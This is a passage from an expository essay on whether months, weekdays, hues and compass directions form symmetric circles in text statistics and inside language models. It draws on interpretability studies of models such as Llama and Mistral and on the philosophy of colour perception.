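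The eigenvalues fit the predicted pairs less closely. In the first plane, the unequal pair stretches the circle into an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide, and in the second the stretch is about 8%. The gap within the first pair (0.58) is also not much smaller than the gap between the two pairs (0.71), so the pairing might not be apparent from the four eigenvalues alone. It is convincing only because the eigenvectors lie mostly in the predicted planes.

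Some of this irregularity is probably noise. In a corpus of this size, a given pair of months would fall within sixteen words of each other only about 18 times by chance. Real pairs do so more often, but counts of that order still vary a good deal. The average of the second pair is 0.44 times the average of the first, close to the 0.42 in the table for q = 0.6. This is only a consistency check, because q is a free parameter and can be chosen to match a wide range of ratios.

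The R² of 0.87 doesn't by itself show that the months form a ring, since months arranged in a line could give a similar value. Suppose the association between two months fell by 40% for each month separating them, with December and January eleven months apart. Averaging the table by interval around a ring would still give an R² of 0.89, or 0.76 without the entries for each month with itself.

Karkada and colleagues provide better evidence that the ring closes, using a much larger corpus of 2.72 billion words from Wikipedia. The entries for the months showed the shifted-row pattern, and the exponential curve with wrapping fitted them well, except for the entries for each month with itself. That misfit adds roughly the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it changes their ratios but not their order. The vectors for the months formed a closed loop, while the same method gave an open curve for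 historical years. Karkada and colleagues also treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, and the vectors for the 365 dates followed waves with whole numbers of cycles per year, as a closed ring requires.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the ring with a cruder statistic. They used no model. They divided WikiText-103, another collection of Wikipedia articles, into blocks of twenty lines or paragraphs and recorded only whether each of 10,000 common words appeared in a block. Ordinary correlations between the months were cyclic, and the first two principal components of the columns for the twelve months formed a circle. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the formula for M* or on a narrow window.

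They then trained an autoencoder to compress the 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions and reconstruct them. The months again formed a circle, with the vectors for words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointing towards the months they appear with. "December" helps predict "Christmas", so the network performs better when their vectors overlap.

Another experiment by Prieto and colleagues shows that cyclic statistics don't always lead to a circle. They trained non-linear autoencoders of different sizes on artificial data with twelve features whose correlations were cyclic. With fewer than six dimensions, the features lay on a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature got its own direction. The theorem about word embeddings rules out such rearrangements because it fixes the inner products between vectors. Other kinds of network can arrange features with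 the same symmetry in different shapes, depending partly on how much they have to compress the data.

Karkada and colleagues attribute the regularity of the months to the time of year, a hidden influence on which words appear. Passages about winter contain "December" and "ski" more often than passages about summer. If the frequency of every seasonal word rises and falls around its own date in the same way, how often two words appear together depends only on how far apart their dates are. The months still form a circle when all co-occurrences between them are removed, because other seasonal words carry the same information.

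### The month that is also a verb

May fits the symmetry badly because most uses of "may" in text8 are the verb. The word appears 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months. Storan and colleagues kept a use only if it came right after a digit, right before two digits, or next to another month. That left 3,129 uses (16.4%), a count in line with the other months.

Because so few uses are in the right sense, dilution would lower an entry in M* that should be 1 to about 0.28. Filtering the counts raised the average cosine for all twelve months from 0.90 to 0.96.

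The filter introduces some bias. It keeps some uses of "may" because another month is next to them, which inflates the associations that the experiment measures. It also drops sentences such as "they married in May" when no number or other month is nearby. But the other eleven months show the pattern without any filtering, and the correction brings May into line with them.

Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the names of the months without any surrounding text. The representation of May lay off the circle in every layer. When they put "The month of the year is" before each name, the distortion faded from layer to layer and the representations of the months became more circular.

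For word embeddings, the symmetry has to be present in the counts for each string of letters. When another meaning of a word distorts those counts, a large model can recover the symmetry from context, so irregular raw counts don't rule out a regular shape inside the model. The theorem doesn't describe how the model recovers the symmetry, and Karkada and colleagues leave the question open.

### The week and the weekend

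Weekdays have a cycle of seven shifts. If their statistics had the full symmetry, the 28 independent entries in the table of those statistics would reduce to four, one for each interval from zero to three days. The days would also lie on three circles, with consecutive days about 51° apart on the first, 103° on the second and 154° on the third.

Researchers have tested how symmetric text is for weekdays much less than for months. Karkada and colleagues measured months, dates, years and US states. Storan and colleagues mention weekdays as a known example of regular geometry but don't test them. Neither paper reports how often pairs of weekdays appear together.

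The fit may be worse because common English phrases, such as "Saturday and Sunday" and "Monday to Friday", pair particular days. Saturday and Sunday might therefore appear together more often than Tuesday and Wednesday, although the days in each pair are adjacent.

If the weekend is different, no shift except the identity can be a symmetry, because every other shift moves at least one weekend day onto a weekday. The only other symmetry would be the reflection that keeps Wednesday fixed and swaps Tuesday with Thursday, Monday with Friday, and Saturday with Sunday. The group would then have two elements and only one-dimensional irreducible representations, so it would be compatible with a circle but wouldn't predict one.

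People don't treat the seven days alike. In *Mental Representations of Weekdays*, Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (2015) asked visitors to a website which day it felt like. In a normal week, 37.5% of 502 people named the wrong day. If the symmetry included the shifts, the error rate would be the same every day.

| Actual day | Felt like another day |
| --- | --- |
| Monday | 25.4% |
| Tuesday | 65.6% |
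| Wednesday | 40.5% |
| Thursday | 51.4% |
| Friday | 31.8% |
| Saturday | 27.8% |
| Sunday | 20.0% |

The question began with the remark that people sometimes feel they are on the wrong day, which may have encouraged such answers. That could inflate all the percentages, but it doesn't obviously explain why Tuesday's is more than three times Sunday's.

On average, the errors follow the cycle. Of the wrong answers, 74.3% were one day out, 15.5% were two days out and 10.2% were three days out, a decline with distance much like the one for months. But individual days differ a lot from the average, and a symmetry has to hold for each of them.

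In the following week, Monday was a public holiday in Britain and some other countries, and Ellis and colleagues asked 613 people the same question. The error rate on Monday jumped to 69.0%. Monday tended to feel like Sunday and Tuesday like Monday, and the lag lasted until the weekend. The calendar cycle was the same in both weeks, so people must also judge the day by how long ago they were last off work.

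A second experiment timed how long students took to say what day it was. They took 612 milliseconds on average on a Monday and 593 on a Friday, but 1,422 on a Wednesday. The averages for Tuesday and Thursday fell in between, but they are uncertain because only thirteen students were tested on each day.

The reflection about Wednesday describes much of this better than the shifts do. Monday and Friday had nearly the same response times. Sixty other students wrote down their associations with each day. They wrote fewer words for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday than for the other days, and the averages for each pair of days that the reflection swaps differed by less than 0.2 words. But the reflection fails for the emotional content of those words. Raters found Monday's associations the least pleasant and Friday's the most pleasant, and these two days were further apart than any other pair on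 three emotional scales combined.

None of this shows what M* looks like for weekdays. Ellis and colleagues also found that Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are rarer than the other days in web pages, books and the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English. That rarity and Friday's cheerful associations would change the seven-by-seven table only if they affected which days people mention together.

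The weekday circle inside models is surprisingly even. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured it in Llama-3.1-8B by averaging the activations for each day over sentences that gave a time and a day. Neighbouring days were between 44.3° and 59.8° apart, compared with 51.4° on a perfectly even circle. No gap differs from that by more than about 8°, so the weekend affects the angles only modestly at most.

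The evidence for weekdays supports a group of seven shifts at most, rather than a continuous group of rotations. A true circle would allow rotations by any angle, and Monday evening would lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues saw hints of this in Mistral 7B, where adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day's representation slightly towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of movement in Llama, but it never exceeded 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused about as much movement. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations for weekdays formed seven clusters with largely empty space between them.

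If a model represents the weekdays as an even circle, pairs of weekdays may be more symmetric in text than people's habits suggest, or the model may have used context to smooth out an uneven table of counts, as Gemma did for May. Counting how often each pair of weekday names appears together in Wikipedia would help a lot in deciding between these explanations. The most useful comparisons would be Saturday–Sunday with Tuesday–Wednesday, and Monday–Friday with Tuesday–Friday. In each comparison, both pairs span the same distance on the circle, and only the weekend gives a reason for their counts to differ.

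## Months and weekdays: whether models compute with the circle

A model that stores the months on a circle could answer "what month is six months after August?" by rotating August's vector 180 degrees to February. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) recounts that small networks trained only on modular addition do work this way.

If a model adds months by rotation, it uses only the group of twelve shifts, which leads to two testable predictions. "Four months after November" should be as easy as "four months after January", because both are turns of 120 degrees. Adding whole years should also make no difference, so one month after February and thirteen months after February should bring the model to the same point on the circle.

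### Changing the starting day

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles that the researchers had found in them. They asked the models 49 weekday questions, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month questions, such as "Four months from January is", covering every starting point and every step up to one full cycle. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, although it has the circles too.

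They then changed the starting day inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found the plane in which the activations for the days came closest to an even circle. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they moved Monday's point in that plane to Thursday's position and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. If the model then answered as though the question had begun with Thursday, it must have taken the starting day from the circle.

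In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with the one from the Thursday question. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer to the weekday questions led the old one by an average of 2.58 logits (the scores a model gives to words before turning them into probabilities). A lead of 2.58 makes one word about 13 times as likely as the other. The plane from the earlier autoencoder search worked nearly as well, with a lead of 2.01. When Engels and colleagues tried points from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

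The experiments support the claim that the models read the starting day off the circle, but they don't establish how the models then compute the answer. They change which day the model starts from, and any method that begins by reading the day off the circle would then give the new answer, including rotation and converting the day to a number. IAIFI, a research institute with which Michaud is affiliated, made a broader claim when it described the circles as "the actual computational machinery the models use to reason about time".

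To decide between these, we need to know how the model combines the starting day with the number of days. The intervention lost its effect around layers 15 to 17, because by then the model had copied the starting day to the end of the question, where it works out the answer. At that position in Mistral, the answers formed no visible circle until Engels and colleagues subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days could each explain separately. A clear circle then appeared in layer 25.

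They took this as a sign that late layers might use trigonometry. One such method, the "clock" algorithm, relies on the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

which turns products of the inputs' coordinates into a coordinate of their sum. But a model that found the answer by another route could also place it on a circle afterwards.

The same doubt applies to a later experiment in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026). They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B over questions with the same answer and joined the averages with a smooth curve. When they moved the activation along the curve, the answer passed through the neighbouring days or months in order. When they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days. The shape therefore affects the output, but they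 intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the end of the calculation. They got the same result with letters and ages, which lie on open curves, so the effect doesn't require a cycle.

Gupta and colleagues found that the output changed smoothly only when they intervened late in the model. When they moved a weekday's activation around the circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The model could still rotate by whole days, since that needs only seven positions.

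### Where the model combines the inputs

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole calculation in Llama-3.1-8B for questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. For steps of up to one cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

Most errors came when the answer wrapped past the end of the cycle. For months, the model was right on all 66 questions whose answer fell in the same calendar year and wrong on about a third of the 78 whose answer fell in the next. Rotation does not explain this difference.

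This is weak evidence by itself, because Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model, made only one mistake when Engels and colleagues tested it on the same 144 combinations. They worded the question differently and counted only month names as possible answers. Trouble with wrapping may therefore depend on the model version or on how researchers word and score the question.

Feucht and colleagues also searched each layer of the model for a few directions that held a single part of the question, such as the starting month. They tested these directions by copying their contents from one question into another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

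The model combines the starting month and the number of months in the MLP of layer 18, the part of the layer in which individual neurons transform the activation. Just before the MLP, copying the starting month had the expected effect 93% of the time, and copying the number of months did so 98% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but copying the answer now worked 85% of the time. The model also combines the inputs in this layer for weekdays, hours and plain additions such as "6+8=".

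If the model combined the inputs by rotating around the calendar, the answers should lie on a circle at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, but they searched only the five directions of greatest variation. Engels and colleagues saw no circle of answers in those directions in Mistral before they removed the influence of the inputs. Feucht and colleagues could have missed a circle at layer 18 for the same reason.

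### August as the number eight

Copying the model's internal state between calendar questions and ordinary sums gives more convincing evidence. Feucht and colleagues suspected that the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. If so, the state after layer 18 should work as the number 14 when copied into an unrelated addition problem.

Copying that state from a month question into an addition problem usually worked. The model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Copying in the other direction produced the expected month, such as February for "6+8=", about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. For weekdays and hours, this worked at least 40% of the time.

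Questions with the same answer but different sums also gave different numbers. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve, but in the addition problem the model output 9 for the first and 21 for the second. So at layer 18 it has not yet subtracted whole years, which a rotation around the calendar would have done automatically.

This also helps explain the model's errors. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its state into an addition problem can reveal the correct sum, 30. The correct sum appeared in 63% of such tests on month questions that the model had answered incorrectly. So the model often adds correctly but fails to convert the sum back to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model makes that conversion.

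### Circles of two, five and ten

The addition itself takes place on circles, but they belong to the decimal number system. Llama represents a number by its position on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company behind the research, works through 6 + 8:

| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of 14 |
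| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The model does a separate modular addition on each circle, and the resulting positions together identify the sum. It uses cyclic groups here, but not the ones that match the calendar. Twelve steps around a circle of ten end two places past the start, so 2 and 14 are 72 degrees apart even though both mean February. Apart from the constant pattern, the irreducible representations of the twelve monthly shifts have periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 months, and only the one with period 2 also appears among the number circles. None of the nonconstant representations of the seven weekday shifts appears there.

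To test whether these circles affect the answer, Feucht and colleagues learned the circles' directions from addition problems alone, then used them to change the sum in calendar questions. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7 (3 + 4), so changing it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average the answers moved as intended, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, the answers to some questions, such as "three months after January", hardly changed.

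Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, that write the sum into the activation. The model uses the same neurons for all four tasks. Each neuron multiplies two quantities. On the hour questions, 17 of them multiply one quantity that depends mainly on the starting hour by another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. The clock identity requires such products. The table shows the model's accuracy with either these neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP switched off.

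| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 on | The 28 off | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays, steps of 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, steps of 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, steps of 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to solving calendar problems. Without them, the model still does much better than guessing, so other parts must also contribute, and they could use a different method.

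The evidence for weekdays is less clear. To turn a day into a number, the model needs a starting point, which a cyclic symmetry doesn't supply. January is the first month by convention, but people disagree about which day begins the week. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday sums into addition problems, the results were four too high, as if Monday were 5. When they changed the sums directly, the most consistent numbering made Saturday 0. The two numberings agree on Saturday, which would be 10 if Monday were 5, because 10 and 0 share a position on the circles with periods two, five and ten. Still, Feucht and colleagues say they know only that the model uses the addition neurons, not how it numbers the days.

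### A follow-up and other models

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained Llama-3.1-8B further on month questions. The original model got 36.3% right on sums of up to 96, and training on the correct answers for sums of up to 24 raised this to 71.9%. The training also brought the activations closer to ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, increasing R² by an average of 0.23, compared with about 0.04 for other periods.

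In another version, they gave the model no answers and trained it only to place the starting month and the number of months closer to their ideal positions on the circles of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, which would be surprising if the model worked by rotating around a circle of twelve.

But the number circles are only part of the mechanism. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved positions on those circles into the original model, its accuracy reached only 37.3%. When they copied the sixteen directions that training had changed most, they recovered most of the gain. So training on the circles must also have changed something outside them that the model needs.

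Both studies used one model, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that others work the same way. Other models have similar number codes. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues found components that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. In one Pythia model, they trained a simple classifier to read the last digit of a number from its representation. Without further training, the classifier gave the correct position modulo ten for 94 of 102 other items, including months, days and letters. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a separate circle for each decimal digit in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. These findings don't show that the models use the code to add months.

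Mistral's errors look different from those of Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues list all 19 of its wrong answers on months, and 18 are off by one month. It failed on 9% of the questions that stayed within the year and 17% of those that wrapped past December, a much smaller gap than Llama's. With "seven months", it failed on three of the five questions that stayed within the year and four of the seven that wrapped, so the number of months added seems to have mattered more than the wrapping. Both an imprecise rotation and ordinary addition with an imprecise value for seven would produce errors like these.

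### What the circle is for

The symmetry argument derives the circle from how often months appear together in text, so it applies whether or not the model can do calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has the circle but fails the arithmetic questions. Llama-3.1-8B probably uses the circle to identify the starting month, which it then converts into a number. This conversion only requires the twelve points to be distinct, so an irregular arrangement would work as well.

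A model can still use the symmetry to predict text, because one rule based on a month's position on the circle could predict seasonal words for all twelve months. Such a rule uses the circle's shape but not the group operation, which combines two shifts. Representation theory can therefore explain why the months form a circle even if the model never rotates it.

Other kinds of calendar question might still involve rotation. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", or questions about how far apart two months are. For forward counting, Mistral 7B is the obvious model to try next. Researchers could copy its state after "one month after February" and "thirteen months after February" into an addition problem. The results should be 3 and 15 if Mistral adds as Llama does, but the same if it uses rotation.

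## Hues

The colours of a rainbow run along a line from red to violet, but the hues people see form a circle, because purples that match no single wavelength fill the gap between violet and red. This circle has no agreed unit like the month, so we have to decide what it means to move every hue forward by the same amount before we can ask whether a rotation is a symmetry.

Colour systems space hues differently around the colour circle. The Natural Color System (NCS) spaces four "unique" hues equally, in the order red, yellow, green, blue. A hue is unique if some shade of it doesn't look like a mixture. For example, one green looks neither bluish nor yellowish, but every purple looks partly red and partly blue. The Munsell system spaces five hues equally, adding purple between blue and red. HSV, a scheme used in computer graphics, puts red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°.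 A quarter turn therefore takes red to yellow in the NCS but to a yellowish green in HSV.

### What a rotation would have to preserve

A symmetry of the hue circle should at least preserve how similar any two hues look. If it must also map unique hues to unique hues and opposite hues to opposite hues, the NCS circle has eight candidate symmetries, the same rotations and reflections as a square of the four seasons.

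Most rotations and reflections of the hue circle don't preserve the number of shades that people can tell apart between two colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* points out that people distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. In Munsell's spacing, the gap from blue to red is two fifths of the circle, while the gaps from red to yellow, yellow to green and green to blue are one fifth each. A symmetry has to map the wide gap onto itself, so the only ones left are the identity and the reflection that swaps red with blue and yellow with green. That reflection also fails if warm colours have to stay warm.

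### The inverted spectrum

Philosophers have studied these transformations because of a puzzle about other minds. In 1689 John Locke supposed that a violet might produce in one person the idea that a marigold produces in another. Both people would still call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so Locke thought no one could discover the difference. Sundström explains in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion* (2002) that such an inversion requires two people's experiences to differ in quality but share the same structure. The map from one person's colours to the other's must therefore be a symmetry of colour space.

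A half turn that takes every hue to its opposite, which is the natural reading of Locke's case, would be detectable. Yellows are most vivid when they are light, and blues and reds when darker. Someone with the half turn would judge the most vivid colours she calls blue lighter than the most vivid ones she calls yellow. She would also fail to distinguish some bluish reds that other people can tell apart.

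The psychologist Stephen Palmer identified three transformations in 1999 that avoid the problem with light yellows. One reverses red and green, another reverses blue and yellow as well as black and white, and the third reverses all three pairs. With the identity, they form a group of four elements in which each element is its own inverse. None of the three is only a rotation of the hue circle. Reversing all three pairs turns the circle halfway, but it also exchanges light and dark.

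These three transformations work only if they don't have to preserve colour categories. *Categorical colour geometry* lists the eleven basic colour terms of English as black, grey, white, red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown. Reversing red and green sends orange to a yellowish green and purple to a bluish green, neither of which has a basic name. Reversing all three pairs sends orange to a bluish green, which also lacks a basic name. Reversing blue–yellow and black–white exchanges orange with purple, but it sends pink to a dark red and brown to a pale purplish blue, which have no basic names either.

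Philosophers such as C. L. Hardin have used asymmetries of this kind to argue against undetectable inversion. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* goes through the possible inversions of hue and concludes that people could detect all of them. In reply, Sydney Shoemaker proposed a perceiver who sees only shades of grey, for whom light and dark could be reversed, and Ned Block imagined people much like us who find it as natural to name light green as to name light red. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reject both replies, arguing that any possible space of perceived qualities must be asymmetrical.

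Shoemaker's and Block's replies may rescue the thought experiment, but they don't show that ordinary human colour vision has a symmetry. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected similarity judgments for 93 colours and used an algorithm to match different groups' judgments without using colour labels. If colour space were nearly symmetric, an inverted match would fit about as well as the correct one. But the algorithm aligned the judgments of people with typical colour vision, which is evidence against a close symmetry among those colours.

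### Names and associations

An argument about colour experience can ignore colour names, but a corpus contains words rather than hues. Colour words would share a rotational symmetry of the hue circle only if the rotation moved the range of hues that each word covers onto the range of another word. English basic colour terms don't fit this pattern. Orange lies between red and yellow, and purple between blue and red, but no basic term lies between yellow and green or between green and blue.

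Languages also differ in how many colour words they use. *Colour in Translation Data Models and Benchmarking for Cross Linguistic Colour Naming* estimates that speakers need 47 colour names in American English, 27 in French and 7 in Himba, a language of Namibia, to cover the same colour space. A group of hue shifts that fitted the words of one language would therefore not fit those of another.

*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* tested a rotation of colour names. People learned invented colour terms from one another in chains, starting from random systems. The researchers compared the system at the end of each chain with the World Color Survey, a large collection of naming data from many languages. They then rotated each system by up to 20 steps of hue, and the match was significantly worse at the largest rotation (t(19) = −5.95). Rotation would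 have made no difference if the systems matched real languages only because neighbouring colours shared a name, so colour terms have preferred positions on the hue circle.

Perception probably explains only some of these preferences. One theory predicts that languages group colours so that colours with the same name look as similar as possible and colours with different names look as different as possible. According to *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, the theory's predictions match languages with six colour terms much better than most random groupings do. But for French, which has eleven terms, the predicted grouping resembles a random grouping at least as often as it resembles French. Colour words could therefore be less symmetric than colour vision.

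People also need to talk about some colours much more than others. Across 130 languages, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues estimated that this need varies up to 30-fold between regions of colour space. M* cancels differences in frequency, so the unequal need doesn't by itself break a symmetry.

Unequal associations are a greater obstacle. If we replaced every colour word in a corpus with the next one around the circle, true sentences about blood and grass would become false. The link between "red" and "blood", like the one between "December" and "gifts", needn't affect the table for the colour words themselves. But associations between particular colours can affect it, since writers mention red with blue when they cover American elections and red with green when they describe traffic lights.

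How much these links disturb M* is an open question. Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Storan and colleagues tested colour words.

### How a loop differs from a rotational symmetry

Hues can form a closed loop even if no rotation preserves their statistics. Whether they form a loop is a topological question that depends on which hues are neighbours and whether the path through them returns to its start, so stretching or bending the loop doesn't change the answer. Rotational symmetry is a metric property, which requires the distance between any two hues to stay the same when both move forward by the same step.

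Suppose an embedding places four colour words at their HSV angles on the unit circle. The inner product of two words' vectors is then the cosine of the angle between them.

| | red (0°) | yellow (60°) | green (120°) | blue (240°) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| yellow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| green | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| blue | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The four words lie on a circle in the right order, but they are not evenly spaced, so moving each word to the next is not a symmetry. That shift takes yellow and green, whose inner product is 0.5, to green and blue, whose inner product is −0.5. The table's two non-zero eigenvalues are 2.5 and 1.5, while even spacing would make both 2. The only symmetry apart from the identity is the reflection that swaps red and green.

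R² can make this failure look mild. Averaging the table by step around the circle still gives 0.73, or 0.40 without the diagonal.

Measuring steps along the embedded loop instead of using HSV angles would restore the symmetry for a continuous range of hues on a perfect circle. However, we would then be using the shape to define the rotation that was supposed to explain it. The method also fails for most loops that bend through several dimensions. Respacing the hues can make distances along such a loop equal, but distances across it may still differ.

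### Colour in models trained on text

Researchers have long used colour to test whether a model can learn about perception from text alone. They usually compare the model with CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances approximate equal perceived differences. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that simple models based on pointwise mutual information, which is calculated from word counts, capture part of that structure. BERT, a language model from 2018, captured it markedly better.

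*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derived layouts of 20 colours from language models and from how often colours appear together in images. Both resembled the perceptual layout. The paper did not fit the language layout to CIELAB by linear regression, because that distorts distances and overfits with so few colours. Avoiding a linear fit is especially important when studying symmetry, because it can turn an ellipse into a circle.

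Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found a clearer loop. They put colour names from a large online survey into a short question about an object's colour and used an OpenAI embedding model to get a vector for each question. In the first three principal components, the colours formed a rough loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red, whereas ordering them by wavelength would have produced a line with two ends. However, the choice of names favoured a loop, because the researchers removed colours with low saturation or high brightness, names that didn't obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers.

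They also tested whether distance along the loop was proportional to the difference in hue, as even spacing would require. They judged this "weakly plausible" for colours. For dates of the year, distance along the loop and difference in date had a correlation of 0.97. So the evidence that the colours form a loop is better than the evidence that they are evenly spaced around it. Even exactly equal spacing wouldn't establish a rotational symmetry, because the test doesn't measure distances across the loop.

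*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compares six models with the CIELAB colour space, layer by layer, using people's descriptions of colours, such as "dark green", in several languages. Its main score is 1 when two sets of items have the same pattern of similarities and close to 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

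| Comparison | Highest score in any layer | Score in last layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English descriptions and CIELAB, samples of 122 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.08–0.17 |
| With a basic colour term | 0.31–0.41 | 0.06–0.16 |
| Without a basic colour term | 0.07–0.10 | 0.03–0.06 |

The ranges cover the five models trained only on text. The match with perception was weak. It was strongest in the early layers, except in one model for descriptions without a basic colour term. Loyola and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "sky blue" and "blood red" give early layers some perceptual structure, which later layers lose as they specialise in predicting the next word.

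The models' representations of colours matched better between languages than they matched CIELAB. When Loyola and colleagues compared descriptions of the same colours in pairs of languages, the average score was between 0.56 and 0.71 at the input, depending on the model, and between 0.29 and 0.56 in the last layer. They attribute this agreement to shared patterns in how languages name colours. The agreement doesn't imply a symmetry, because two languages can have the same uneven arrangement of colours.

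A low score against CIELAB doesn't rule out a loop either, because CIELAB also includes lightness and saturation. A linear classifier could still distinguish warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy from layer 6 of Mistral 7B. That task requires the model to separate two broad regions of the hue circle, but not to space the hues within them evenly.

Two tables of colour similarities can also agree on which colours are broadly similar but differ in the detailed distances that a symmetry has to preserve. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* compared colour similarities from GPT-4 with human judgments. The judgments of people with atypical colour vision had a correlation of 0.67 with GPT-4's, but an algorithm that had to match the individual colours without labels got only 1.08% right.

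### Bunched greens in vision-language models

The most detailed measurements come from models that process images as well as text. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. They showed the models images of shapes in 100 hues, equally spaced around the HSV circle. For each hue they averaged the activations, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1.

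The 100 vectors formed a closed loop, but those for hues that people call green bunched together. Savietto and colleagues also plotted, for each hue h, how similar its vector v was to the vector for the hue Δ degrees further on:

gₕ(Δ) = v(h) · v(h + Δ).

Under a rotational symmetry, this curve would be the same for every starting hue. The bunching breaks that condition, since a step between two greens changes the vector less than an equal step elsewhere. On average, similarity fell over the first 90 degrees and then rose. The rise is compatible with a symmetry, because the kernel can have any shape as long as it depends only on the step.

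The three models' tables of similarities were very alike, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. Savietto and colleagues link the bunching to language categories but leave open whether the language model's vocabulary causes it. The HSV circle may be partly responsible, because equal steps in HSV don't look equally large to people and a wide stretch of the circle looks green. Networks can also develop uneven hue categories without training on language. *Alignment and Refinement* compared 21 networks, some trained on images alone and others on images and language, and found categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow in the first layer of both kinds.

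The models do use these colour vectors. In tests on real photographs, Savietto and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that represented an object's colour with the vector for another colour. The models then reported the new colour 85% to 96% of the time. Qwen, for example, described a red rose as blue. This replacement requires a separate vector for each colour, but not a rotation that works for all hues.

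In another task, the models had to choose which of several coloured squares was closest to a target colour. Savietto and colleagues measured how clearly the chosen square stood out from the rest, using either HSV angles or the models' own vectors. Both measures predicted the models' choices about equally well, with accuracies of 67% to 75%. But the vector measure correlated more strongly with the models' confidence (0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for HSV angles). The uneven spacing therefore helps predict how confident the models are.

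## Compass directions

Unlike hues, compass directions have an exact symmetry. A quarter turn takes north to east, east to south, south to west and west to north, and it preserves the angle between any two directions. Neighbouring directions are 90 degrees apart by definition, so nobody has to choose a spacing.

### The group of the square

The four turns form the cyclic group Z₄, as with the seasons, and adding reflections gives the eight-element symmetry group of a square. One reflection swaps north and south, another swaps east and west, and two more exchange the axes, for example by swapping north with east and south with west. All eight symmetries preserve the relation "is opposite to", but only the turns preserve "is clockwise from".

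Turns form a group, so combining two turns gives another turn. For example, a right turn followed by an about-turn is a left turn. Relations such as "is north of" don't form a group. Suppose a church is directly north of a school, and the school is directly south of a library. The church could be north of the library, south of it or in the same place. "South of" is therefore the reverse of "north of" but not its group inverse, because combining the two doesn't always lead back to the starting place. In *Integrating existing cone-shaped and projection-based cardinal direction relations*, Isli describes two systems for reasoning with these relations, and both depend on tables that list the possible results of each combination.

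### Compass words in English

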